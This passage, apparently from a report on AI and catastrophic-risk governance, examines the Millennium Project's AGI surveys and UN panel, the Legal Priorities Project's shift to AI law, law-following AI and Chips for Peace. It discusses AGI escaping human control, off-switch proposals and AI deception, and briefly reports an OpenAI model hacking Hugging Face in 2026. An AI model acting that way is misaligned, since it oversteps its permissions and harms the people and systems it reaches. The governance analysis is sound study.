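If the true number is 5, A's reasons would have brought the median much closer to it. When A gives way instead, the median stays at 20 but the experts agree even more closely, so the panel looks most certain in the case where it has learned nothing.

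The choice of panel matters just as much, because organizers tend to invite people who care about the subject, and people who think the questions are misguided may not answer. Exchanging views can't correct a blind spot that the whole panel shares. *Delphi Critique* compares the method with the professional standards for opinion questionnaires and the scientific standards for experiments on people. Pollsters should be able to say which population their sample represents, and experimenters should compare a panel that exchanges views with one that doesn't, but Delphi organizers usually do neither.

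Many Delphi questions are about what governments should do, and later events cannot prove the answers right. The results therefore summarize the preferences of the invited participants. They can still be useful to a diplomat who wants a list of options and the arguments about each.

### The State of the Future Index

The State of the Future Index combines many indicators into a single measure of whether the world's outlook is improving. Ted Gordon, Glenn's longtime colleague, developed it in 2000, according to The Millennium Project's *World Building State of the Future Index*. For a ten-year outlook, the team usually collects 20 years of data on each indicator, estimates missing values, and forecasts each indicator with standard statistical techniques, as *Producing State of the Future Indexes Using the International Futures Model* (2024) explains. Experts judge the best and worst plausible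 values of each indicator in ten years and how much weight it should get. The project has used a Real-Time Delphi to reassess these judgments, according to Di Berardo's *2030 State of the Future Index* (2022).

A simplified index with two invented forecasts shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose life expectancy will rise from 73 to 75 years and carbon emissions will grow from 36 to 39 billion tonnes. On a scale where 70 years is the worst plausible value and 80 the best, the life expectancy score rises from 0.3 to 0.5. On a scale where 45 billion tonnes is the worst and 30 the best, the emissions score falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

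With the same data and forecasts, the index can stay level, rise or fall depending on the weights. With equal weights, it stays at 0.45. If life expectancy counts twice as much as emissions, it rises from 0.40 to 0.47, and the world seems to be improving. If emissions count twice as much as life expectancy, it falls from 0.50 to 0.43.

The Millennium Project's *State of the Future Index* acknowledges that calculating the index involves "many subjective decisions". It says the index is not a projection and is meant only to show how a change in one variable affects the others. For example, a policy that reduces corruption might unexpectedly lower the index through its effects on other variables. But in *State of the Future 20.0*, Abeyagoonasekera calls the index a compass that "projects the world's condition to 2035" through 29 variables. Readers are also likely to interpret a single line on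 a graph as a projection.

The index is least useful for the disasters that concern the other organizations in this field. Its twenty years of data include no nuclear war and no loss of control over AI, so a forecast from past trends can't predict either.

### Questions for 55 leaders in AI

The Millennium Project began its AGI study with interviews. For the study, it defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems at least as well as people. This definition is stricter than the common one, because a system could do most office work without being able to edit its own code.

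The Millennium Project's team wrote 22 questions about values, governance and control, including how countries could cooperate while racing each other for leadership, whether some controls might be counterproductive, and whether future AGIs should have rights. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute funded this phase, according to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026).

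The project describes the result as the views of 55 AGI leaders from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. But in a presentation to its planning committee, The Millennium Project (2023) reported that it had interviewed about 25 people and "documented" another 30. It had also searched conferences, podcasts and other internet sources, so it probably assembled those 30 sets of views from public statements. Public statements are legitimate evidence, but the project's publicity gives the impression that all 55 people answered its questions.

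In August 2023 the Millennium Project published its findings in *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*. It concluded that no existing form of governance was ready for AGI. It also said that effective enforcement might need extraordinary powers, including military ones, and that governments might have to limit research to gain time. Glenn was already calling for a UN convention and a UN agency on AGI, months before the wider panel rated any proposals.

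### What the wider panel rated

The Millennium Project then recruited a broader panel, because governing AGI would also involve politicians, lawyers, diplomats and ethicists. The survey was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. According to the project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question.

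Later descriptions are less careful. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that 335 people assessed the proposals, which is roughly the number who signed in. The organization's general overview calls the 229 respondents AGI experts, although many came from other fields.

The participants came through the nodes and the project's other contacts, so the panel reflects where the network is strong. Europeans made up 39%, North Americans 22%, Latin Americans 19%, Asians 17% and Africans 3%. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men. Glenn and Gordon are also listed as participants, so the panel wasn't fully independent of its organizers.

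The participants rated 41 possible requirements on a scale up to 10, and the project ranked them by the share who gave a 9 or a 10. The table shows the three highest and three lowest.

| Proposal | Share giving a 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI can't disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent people from intervening | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| No unauthorized person or machine can operate or change an AGI | 73% |
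| Software inside each AGI connects it to regulators for continuous auditing | 29% |
| An AGI has a rich capacity for self-reflection and compassion | 29% |
| The designers of a UN agency learn from the verification rules of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

The most popular proposals describe how a safe AGI should behave, and few people would argue against them. Proposals that need inspectors or government powers for enforcement did worse. Only 47% of the panel gave a 9 or 10 to unannounced inspections, and 38% to intercepting the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders.

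A low score in this ranking doesn't mean that the panel rejected a proposal, since one that everybody rated 8 would have scored zero. But the low scores should have affected the project's advice, and the summary still recommends all three of the lowest-rated proposals without giving their ratings.

The comments are often more useful than the percentages. Several participants pointed out that shutting down an AGI that runs a hospital or a power grid could itself cause harm, and that an attacker might use the off-switch. One suggested switching off separate modules instead. Another objected that nobody knows what would count as proof that an AGI shares human values. Yet 60% gave a 9 or 10 to the idea that AGIs should respect Asimov's three laws of robotics, even though, as one participant noted, Asimov invented the laws for his fiction and repeatedly showed how they fail. A panel with more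 technical specialists might have rated the idea lower.

The panel also judged how effective five models of global governance would be.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and non-profits that uses narrow AI systems to monitor AGI | 51% | 19% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares some tasks with existing UN and trade bodies | 47% | 25% |
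| Decentralized AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centers | 42% | 36% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

About 180 people rated each model. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the order of closely ranked models is unreliable. The panel gave almost equal support to a UN agency and to AGI that nobody owns, although an agency would struggle to license a system with no owner. The results support the claim that many participants wanted some form of global governance, but they don't show which form.

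*Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025) brings the interviews and ratings together in a book of about 200 pages. It also includes a 2050 scenario in which AGI frees people from the need to work and, for comparison, the AI system Claude's answers to the 22 questions. The futurist David Wood helped write the questions and carried out some of the interviews. His review, *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025), observes that the book contains many contradictory suggestions. Wood and Glenn also helped write five more scenarios, which run to 2035 and range from failure to success.

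### The panel for the Council of Presidents

Because of the study, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The Council consists of all former presidents of the Assembly and dates from 1992, according to *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), which compares it to Britain's House of Lords. The Council has less power than the Lords, which can amend and delay laws. It can advise and lobby, but it has none of the Assembly's powers, and only member states can vote in the Assembly.

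News reports blurred this difference. Nine people had written the report in their personal capacities for a group of former office-holders, and no government had approved it, but NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* attributed the warning to the United Nations.

The nine included prominent figures such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both joined the Existential Risk Observatory's summit events, and Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Others had closer links to the campaign. Mariana Todorova chairs the project's Bulgarian node, and Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had helped pay for the first phase of the study.

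The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced in May 2025 that the panel had submitted its report to the president of the Assembly. The panel expected that AGI could emerge within the decade. It warned that AGI might escape human control, help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, or concentrate wealth and power in a few countries and companies. It also warned that a badly managed transition could deprive people of AGI's benefits, such as new medicines and an end to poverty.

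The panel made five recommendations. The last column of the table comes mainly from *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides Glenn prepared for the Council a year later.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A special session of the General Assembly on AGI | Governments would discuss the other four proposals | Glenn still hoped that member states would request one |
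| A global observatory | Track research and warn governments early | Glenn wanted the UN's new scientific panel to set up a working group on AGI |
| International certification | Check that systems are secure, honest and under control | Glenn reported no progress |
| A framework convention | Set shared aims, levels of risk and limits that developers must not cross | The Future of Life Institute was working on a draft treaty |
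| A UN agency for AGI | Begin with a study of whether it is feasible | Glenn proposed a resolution to create a "committee of the willing" to carry out the study |

These proposals are more cautious than Glenn's 2023 call for an agency that would enforce rules. The convention's requirements would depend on the level of risk (Glenn, 2026). Some systems would only have to meet standards, others would need a license, and the riskiest work might take place in joint research facilities. A framework convention can begin with general aims and leave detailed rules until later, which makes it easier for governments to sign but delays any effect on developers.

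The panel also defines AGI differently from the survey. The UN report covers systems that match or surpass people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, whether or not they can edit their own code. The survey ratings don't transfer directly to the UN proposals, because a participant who wanted strict rules for a self-modifying machine might want lighter ones for a very capable assistant.

### What the UN has done

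Glenn and Todorova took the report to New York in September 2025, during the Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. The Millennium Project (2025) reports that they addressed the Council, which adopted a declaration mentioning AGI, and later spoke to the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock. Glenn (2025) wrote in *Mini Trip Report* that arrangements to brief member states were under way, and that the dinner discussion with Baerbock had covered an AGI working group within the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

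The scientific panel had the best chance of taking up Glenn's ideas, and Bengio, who had served under Glenn, became one of its co-chairs. But Glenn's slides quote Bengio as saying that the panel had no AGI working group, although one group was studying AI systems with the wrong aims. Most members worried more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. According to Bengio, both industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics resisted more hypothetical subjects. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI, but not loss of control as a plausible outcome.

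The 40-member panel published its first assessment the week before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026) lists the assessment's seven subjects, which include security, the economy, human rights and child safety. The term AGI does not appear in the list. However, a United Nations page quotes the panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, as warning of risks "to our species".

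The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July and lasted two days. It involved 1,800 organizations and other bodies and more than 4,000 people, according to its co-chairs in the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026). The co-chairs planned to write a summary, and the next meeting will take place in New York in 2027. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, called the risks very real but said that governments should manage them without stopping innovation. The format lets many countries state their views, but the summary is not binding.

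Some of the UN's work resembles the recommendations of Glenn's panel but began earlier. Governments agreed to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, eight months before Glenn's panel reported. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, had already included a section on an international AI agency. The Council's declaration is the clearest sign that the campaign affected a text, but the Council had commissioned the panel's report. Glenn's slides list no government that had adopted any of the five recommendations.

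The campaign continues through open letters. According to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, an earlier letter asked the Assembly's president for a special session and for a convention with separate sections on narrow AI and AGI. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) discusses a later letter sent through the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term global problems. In his slides, Glenn also suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments, could draft a model licensing law. This might be more practical, because a parliament can adopt such a law without waiting for a treaty.

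### Objections and replies

Some participants in the Delphi survey thought it was too early to design a governance system. One argued that no global model could work until AGI is mature and its dangers are well understood. Glenn replies that licensing and a UN agency must be in place before companies release AGI, because self-improving systems could later develop into a superintelligence beyond human control. He compares this to the way parents have to influence their children before the children become adults.

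The analogy holds only if AGI will naturally grow into something more powerful, which is one of the things skeptics doubt. Glenn's better argument is that negotiations take time. In January 2026 he cited a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AGI could arrive within three to five years, and governments could easily need that long to agree on a convention. But Glenn's deadline may already have passed. His slides define "early AGI" as systems that equal or surpass people in diverse cognitive tasks, and he notes that some say it already exists. The deadline could then apply only to systems that improve themselves, which he expects in two to five years.

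Wood shares this urgency, but he would rather pause work on any AI that could lead to self-improving AGI than try to govern AGI as it arrives. He puts the chance of a pause at about two in three, while one reader of his estimate put it at 1%. A convention is less demanding than a pause, but it needs many of the same things, including agreement between rivals and a way to detect cheating.

The survey's participants criticized enforcement in the most detail. Like Barten's podcast hosts, they pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons, and they added that inspectors can at least see a weapon, while AGI would be harder to inspect. One participant expected that ordinary people with powerful computers would eventually be able to build it. Glenn agrees that AGI is harder to manage than nuclear energy, since uranium can't rewrite its own atomic code. This difficulty is a good reason to study an agency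 before founding one, but it also supports the critics' doubts that an agency would work.

Some participants suggested rewards instead of policing. Developers who accept monitoring could get early access to the best chips, or a certificate that investors and government buyers would demand. Such a scheme could attract companies, but it would do little about a government that builds AGI in secret.

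The great powers pose the hardest problem. The survey's questions about licensing covered only nonmilitary AGI, and one participant asked how a civilian agency could control what armed forces build. Another expected AGI to come from unregulated military research. Glenn responds by citing the Cold War, when many people thought nuclear war was inevitable until a shared fear of the arms race led to agreements. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main arms limits directly with each other, and they could count missile silos from space. The precedent supports talks between Washington and Beijing more than a campaign in the General Assembly. It also fits poorly with the survey, in which the lessons of weapons treaties ranked last.

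One advantage of the UN General Assembly is that no country has a veto there, so a majority could hold a special session or start work on a convention even if a great power objected. But the convention would bind only the countries that joined it. The Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty avoids this weakness by requiring both the United States and China to join, but it can't take effect without them.

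A special session could be useful even if it produced no treaty. Wood points out that when a subject is on the Assembly's agenda, every country has to state a position, and no diplomat wants to look uninformed. Foreign ministries that have never considered AGI would have to consult their own experts.

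## The Legal Priorities Project and its turn to AI law

The Legal Priorities Project began by asking which of the world's problems lawyers should work on first. The idea came out of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the fall of 2018. When the project introduced itself to the wider movement in August 2020, Christoph Winter was leading it, and the other founding members were Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett. They were considering a center at a leading law school, but the organization has remained independent.

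### Choosing problems for lawyers

The founders chose subjects based on the size of the problem, how neglected it was, and whether more work on it would help. When a reader asked about nuclear security, the Legal Priorities Project replied that it might include the subject, but that other areas could be more neglected. Nuclear war is an enormous danger, but governments have negotiated treaties on it for decades and many specialists work on them. One more lawyer would probably add less there than in a field with almost no legal research.

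At its launch, the project named AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and institutional design as its focus areas. Its research agenda, *Legal priorities research* (Winter et al., 2021), followed in January 2021. The agenda covered AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and "meta-research", with space governance and animal law as candidates for later. It left out climate change, but the project added a chapter on extreme climate change in 2022.

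Meta-research meant finding out which problems deserve lawyers' time. It was most needed for judging whether law can help with a problem. Counting the articles on a subject shows how neglected it is, but predicting whether a court or legislature will respond to a legal argument is much harder. Martínez and Winter tried to find out by asking law professors.

### What law professors and the public want for future people

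Martínez and Winter surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world, then put some of the same questions to American adults. For the second survey, reported in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they recruited 1,069 people through Prolific, the website that the Existential Risk Observatory uses, but they matched their sample to the US population. They dropped eight people who failed an attention check, a simple multiplication problem.

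Participants saw nine groups in random order. They rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of each group, and then how much it should. The table gives the average answers, and the last column is the second average divided by the first.

| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 61.9 | 93.7 | 1.5 |
| The environment | 40.4 | 84.8 | 2.1 |
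| Animals | 40.8 | 73.0 | 1.8 |
| People born within the next 100 years | 34.4 | 70.0 | 2.0 |
| People in other countries | 38.6 | 67.8 | 1.8 |
| Unions | 50.2 | 67.7 | 1.4 |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 24.9 | 63.0 | 2.5 |
| AI that can feel pleasure and pain | 23.8 | 50.0 | 2.1 |
| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 | 0.6 |

In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Martínez and Winter took these results to show that experts and the public alike want the law to do much more for the far future, and called this a "democratic mandate". They also wrote that the gap between current and desired protection was larger for people in the far future than for any other group. In the public survey, this is true only if the gap is measured as a ratio. In points, it is 38 for people in the far future and 44 for the environment.

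The desired protection for people in the far future was also the third lowest of the nine. Participants wanted more protection for everyone except corporations, but the questions included no trade-offs, a weakness shared by polls about global cooperation.

About 75% of the professors also agreed that there are predictable and feasible ways for law to influence the world at least 100 years from now, and 41% agreed for 1,000 years. But according to the Environmental Law Institute, 86% thought environmental law could influence the world in 100 years. That implies that law in general can, so at least a tenth of the professors contradicted themselves. Winter noticed this, and on the podcast Hear This Idea (2021), he and Martínez said they suspected the professors had committed the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific claim more likely than the general claim that contains it.

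Of the professors surveyed, 84% thought law could reduce long-term risks from climate change, the highest share for any of the seven subjects. The share was 66% for nuclear war, 65% for biological risks and 56% for AI, which came last. The survey predated ChatGPT, and a majority still thought law could help with AI, but on the third test the results gave the project no reason to prefer AI, its later focus, to its other subjects.

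### Constitutions, pandemics and cost-benefit analysis

A second line of work examined how existing law addresses future generations. Araujo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, reviewed every national constitution ever written. By 2021, 81 of the 196 constitutions in force, or 41%, mentioned future generations. Martínez and Winter, however, cite the paper for "roughly one-third", and a 2026 report from an intergovernmental organization cites it for more than half.

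Most mentions before 1990 were in preambles, next to words such as "liberty" and "prosperity". Since then, drafters have increasingly written of rights, needs and responsibilities, mostly in clauses about the environment and natural resources. Many clauses now impose a duty on the state. The Raad van State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, cites the paper in a footnote to its annual report for 2025.

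Clauses about forests and public debt don't help much against an engineered pandemic. Laurens Prins interviewed specialists on such pandemics for the Legal Priorities Project and identified risk factors, ten intermediate objectives and the main actors who could pursue those objectives. He then surveyed experts in science, public health, law and grant-making about which of these mattered most. The project planned the work as an internal report on legal strategies. If it stayed internal, it may have guided a few lawyers and funders, but outsiders can't check it or build on it.

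The work on institutions was more public. American agencies compare the costs and benefits of major regulations before adopting them, but it is easy to leave a small chance of an enormous disaster out of these analyses. In 2022 the project held a writing competition on this problem, with prizes from $2,500 to $30,000. The judges included a Harvard law professor and a retired economist from the White House office that reviews regulations. Alasdair Phillips-Robins won with a paper on catastrophic risk and how agencies deal with uncertainty.

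Discounting means counting future money as worth less than money today. If an agency discounts by 3% a year, a disaster that would cost $1 trillion in 100 years counts as about $52 billion now. At 7%, it counts as about $1.2 billion. The choice of rate can therefore decide whether a safety rule passes, even if everyone agrees about the disaster.

The project's researchers went further with their "Most Important Case Hypothesis", which holds that most of a law's effect on society may come from a few extreme situations. Suppose a rule on laboratories costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of a pandemic that would cost $100 trillion by one in 10,000. The expected benefit is $10 billion, so the rule is worth adopting even if it is only a nuisance in every other situation. But if the true reduction is one in 100,000, the benefit is $1 billion, less than the rule costs. Nobody can measure such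 small changes, so the project hoped that forecasters could estimate them, but it admitted that the approach might fail.

It also planned a better kind of survey, in which judges would decide the same cases on catastrophic risk under different laws. This would show drafters which wording changes decisions, which is more useful to them than knowing how much protection people say they want.

### Who can sue for people not yet born

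A constitutional promise has little effect if nobody can sue the government for breaking it. Courts usually grant standing, the right to bring a case, only to someone the defendant has harmed. People who don't exist yet have suffered no harm, can't hire a lawyer, and can't tell a court what they want.

The two surveys differ on how serious this obstacle should be. Of the professors, 68% saw a reasonable basis in existing law for giving standing to people who will live within the next 100 years, and 51% saw one for people after that. In the public survey, only 44% and 41% thought these groups should be able to sue, although more than 60% said that both include some "persons" whom the law should protect. Many Americans apparently want the law to protect future people without allowing lawsuits on their behalf.

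Suppose a government licenses a toxic waste storage site that will probably leak in 300 years. Judges and drafters of constitutions have found four ways around the problem, and each would treat this case differently.

| Who sues | Example | Would it stop the waste store? |
|---|---|---|
| Living people on behalf of the unborn | *Minors Oposa*, Philippines | Possibly, but few courts accept such claims |
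| Living people, for their own future rights | Germany's climate ruling, 2021 | No, because everyone alive today will be dead |
| Anyone, without having to show an injury | Article 70 of Kenya's constitution | Possibly, as an environmental case |
| A public official for future generations | Hungary's ombudsman | Possibly, if the office is strong enough |

In *Minors Oposa*, a case from the 1990s about logging licenses, the Philippine Supreme Court let children sue for themselves and for future generations. The case is the most famous precedent for the first method. But the children themselves stood to lose the forests, so the court did not have to decide whether someone could sue only for future generations.

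The German case is more important because it changed a national law. Article 20a of the German constitution requires the state, "mindful also of its responsibility toward future generations", to protect the natural foundations of life. Germany's climate law did not specify how the country would cut emissions after 2030. Living people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, arguing that it left such severe cuts for later that the government would have to restrict their freedom.

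As Verfassungsblog's *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2022) explains, the court agreed with them. It first held that judges can enforce Article 20a even though it only imposes a duty on the state. It then used the article to interpret the basic rights of people alive today, found that the law already endangered their future freedom, and declared parts of the law unconstitutional. The court did not recognize any rights of unborn people, and according to Araujo and Koessler, no court had enforced such rights by 2022.

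This approach avoids the standing problem without solving it. The IACL-AIDC Blog post *The Future Rights of Present Generations* presents that as an advantage, because courts need only protect living individuals, as most Western constitutions are designed to do. The ruling helps people who are already alive, such as a child who will be 40 in 2050, but not future generations.

Kenya's constitution comes closest to covering the waste store. According to *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a person can go to court when someone is violating or is "likely" to violate the right to a healthy environment, without showing that anyone has suffered a loss. That right includes having the environment protected for future generations, so a living person holds it and can hire a lawyer. Hungary instead has an ombudsman for future generations, who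 can investigate and can start or intervene in legal proceedings. This office is weaker than the one it replaced, which shows how easily a government can reduce this kind of protection.

Standing is easier to establish for these risks in that an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI could kill people who are alive now, who would have reason to sue for themselves. But it is also harder, because a court would have to act on a danger that is improbable in any given year. Even Kenya's generous rule requires that a violation be likely, and it covers only environmental rights. A plaintiff who argued that a company's new model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would probably lose under all four methods.

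Some lawyers think future people should not have rights at all. In *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, Pinto e Netto objects that campaigners haven't worked out what such rights would mean for standing and remedies, and prefers more coherent legal tools. A commenter on Martínez and Winter's article thinks legislators can't define in advance what violates a duty to "protect the future", so they can only write mission statements. The commenter cites Article 20a as an example, but the German court had enforced that article a year earlier. The commenter also says future people may not share our values. This is a stronger objection to clauses on morals or culture than to clauses on clean water, which future people will certainly need.

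### From the Legal Priorities Project to the Institute for Law & AI

In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of only 3.6 full-time researchers, who worked on future generations, biosecurity, climate, international law and AI, and had seven papers or chapters accepted for publication. In its annual report, published in May 2023, the project announced that AI would become more central to its work. Its fellowship that summer was already only about AI and offered a stipend of $10,000 for 8 to 12 weeks, according to the project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023*.

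The organization changed its name within months. The EA Forum's list of posts under *Institute for Law and AI* shows the old web address on 28 November 2023 and the new name on 7 February 2024.

The organization has explained the change in two ways. On its website, LawAI says it became convinced, after exploring pandemic preparedness and institutional design, that AI was the highest-priority legal challenge of our time, and that there was a clear gap in rigorous research on it. The 2022 report gave five reasons:

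- Transformative AI seemed likely to arrive much sooner than the founders had expected.
- ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made legal scholars and officials take AI seriously.
- Researchers increasingly agreed on useful measures, such as safety tests and controls on computing power.
- Since the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had supported the project, officials and legal academics had become wary of longtermism.
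- The project thought it had already made its case for protecting future generations, so more work on it would achieve less.

The website's account omits the fourth reason, which concerned how the project's ideas would be received rather than how dangerous AI is. That reason doesn't make the change wrong, because an organization that wants to influence officials has to care whether they will listen. "AI law" is easier to promote than "legal longtermism".

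The second reason fits awkwardly with the founders' original tests, because AI was attracting far more lawyers by 2023 than in 2020 and so was less neglected. The project in effect answered that the new attention made legal work more useful, since officials were about to write rules, some of which might be bad. That is reasonable, but it shows how flexible the tests are, since attention from others can count either for or against working on a subject.

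The project planned no new major research on general protection for future generations, fewer surveys of law professors, and less theoretical work. It would write more reports and fewer journal articles, and concentrate on American law because an American company was the most likely to build transformative AI. Others still study constitutional protection for future generations, as the 2026 report by Averchenkova and colleagues shows. Losing the project's work on pandemics probably mattered more, since few lawyers specialize in preventing biological catastrophes.

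### Law-following AI

LawAI's best-known idea is to limit AI agents' obedience to their users. These agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer, such as sending messages, moving money or changing records. In a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article, O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Winter argue that in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should design agents to be loyal to their users only within the law and to refuse illegal actions.

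If an official at a tax agency told an AI agent to collect the private tax records of a political opponent, an agent that simply obeys would do it in seconds. A law-following agent would first work out which actions the task requires, then consider whether each would be illegal if a human employee did it. Since officials may not search tax records for personal or political reasons, it would refuse. Today, such an order needs the cooperation of employees, who may object, leak it to the press or fear prosecution. Replacing them with obedient agents would remove that protection.

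O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that current AI systems can read and interpret laws as they are written. Earlier scholars thought programmers would have to translate laws into computer code, which works for speed limits but not for words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and his co-authors also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, which would not require giving them rights.

Putting this into practice raises three difficult questions.

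The article concentrates on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but an agent may still be subject to several countries' laws. For example, an agent working for an American company may use a server in Germany to handle a French customer's data. Usually it could obey all three countries' laws at once. Sometimes, though, one country demands data that another forbids the company to hand over, and then the agent's only lawful choice is to stop and pass the decision to a person.

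When the law is unclear, an agent could refuse whenever it estimates that the chance of illegality is above some limit. With a limit of 1%, it would refuse much ordinary business, because lawyers can raise doubts about almost anything. With a limit of 40%, users would learn to persuade it with clever legal arguments. A low limit makes sense for actions that could kill someone, and a higher one for minor offenses. An agent could also ask a lawyer, but in the tax example the lawyer must not work for the official who gave the order.

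**How does an agent judge intent?** The same payment can be a gift or a bribe, depending on why someone makes it. An agent often sees only part of a plan, and a user could divide a crime among ten agents, giving each an innocent-looking task.

The most serious objection is that some laws are bad. Some of the people we now admire most broke the law, for example by hiding refugees or helping slaves to escape, and a law-following agent would refuse to help them. In a dictatorship, where the ruler writes the laws, such an agent would be as useful to the ruler as one that simply obeys the ruler's orders.

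The proposal's limits are part of the answer. It mainly aims to stop officials from using machines to violate constitutional and criminal law, so it restrains the government at least as much as the citizen. It also forbids illegal acts without requiring an agent to carry out every legal order, so a developer could train an agent to refuse cruel but legal requests. The alternatives have the same weakness or a worse one. An agent that obeys its user would help a ruler break even the laws that protect people, while an agent that follows its own idea of justice would give the company that trained it power over everyone else.

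This reply works for countries where courts are independent and constitutions protect people, but not for those where the law itself is used to oppress them. It also depends on the law staying decent after AI agents have become common. A government that wins an election could change criminal law and have every agent in the civil service adapt overnight, with none of the reluctance of human officials.

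There is also the technical objection that a rule has no effect unless developers can train agents to follow it reliably. When an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in 2026, it did something that would be a crime for a person. Law-following AI describes what a safe agent would do in that situation, but lawyers can't tell developers how to build one.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's second idea, Chips for Peace, concerns relations between countries. He proposed it in the online magazine *Lawfare* in 2024 and named it after Atoms for Peace, the American program that offered countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s if they agreed not to use it for weapons. Member countries would commit to regulating the most advanced AI within their borders, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and cooperating to keep non-members from undermining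 the first two commitments.

The plan depends on the same narrow supply chain that Barten cites in favor of his conditional treaty. The United States and its allies control most of the production of advanced chips and the machines that make them. They could offer chips or access to AI services only to countries that regulate their AI developers. A country that would gain little from building its own advanced models could then be better off joining.

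Chips for Peace has a practical advantage over the conditional treaty, because a group of allies can start it without China. But China would probably regard it as a way to preserve an American lead, and would have more reason to make its own chips. Once China had enough of its own chips, the members would lose most of their leverage.

Sharing nuclear technology also carried risks. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, with a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI may be easier to share safely because a member could offer access to a model over the internet and later withdraw it, while a reactor is hard to take back. This advantage disappears if a member hands over the chips or publishes the model itself.

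### Work on current law in Europe and the United States

LawAI's other two teams work on laws that already exist or that politicians are debating. The European team studies the EU's AI Act, mainly its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and how officials will enforce those rules. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can show that they comply.

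The act leaves important details open. For example, if a second company retrains a large model for its own purposes, officials must decide when that company takes over the original developer's legal duties. If the threshold is too low, thousands of small firms will have to do safety tests, but if it is too high, a company could make a model more dangerous without anyone being responsible for it. Winter co-wrote a January 2025 report on who should develop which safety tests for AI, according to LawAI's list of publications.

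LawAI says its research "significantly shaped regulatory implementation" in the EU. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups took part in drafting the code of practice, so this claim is as hard to verify as ORCG's.

In the United States, the main dispute over AI law in 2025 was whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a large budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. A president can't cancel state laws by decree, so the order instead directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal money. LawAI's staff published legal analyses of both the proposed ban and the order.

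LawAI calls its analysis "central to key debates" and says that people of all political views consult it. Much of its advice is private, so its influence here is even harder to trace. One possible test is whether a bill's wording changes after LawAI publicly criticizes it, and whether legislators or their staff explain the change.

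## Who pays, and what happened when funders turned to AI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of the field's main donors. Its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2022) lists $427,000 for ALLFED and $115,000 for the Legal Priorities Project. By 2025 the fund's figure for ALLFED was $30,000, and the Legal Priorities Project had become LawAI and dropped every subject except AI. Money isn't among the five reasons it gave for that change, but a group that depends on grants can hardly ignore what grant-makers want.

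### Five ways of paying for the work

László Szombatfalvy gave the Global Challenges Foundation 500 million kronor as an endowment, which it invests to fund its work from the returns. If it spent 4% of the original sum each year, a common rate for endowments, it would have 20 million kronor (roughly $2 million) without fundraising, about double what ALLFED spent in 2024. The actual amount depends on its investment returns and spending since 2012.

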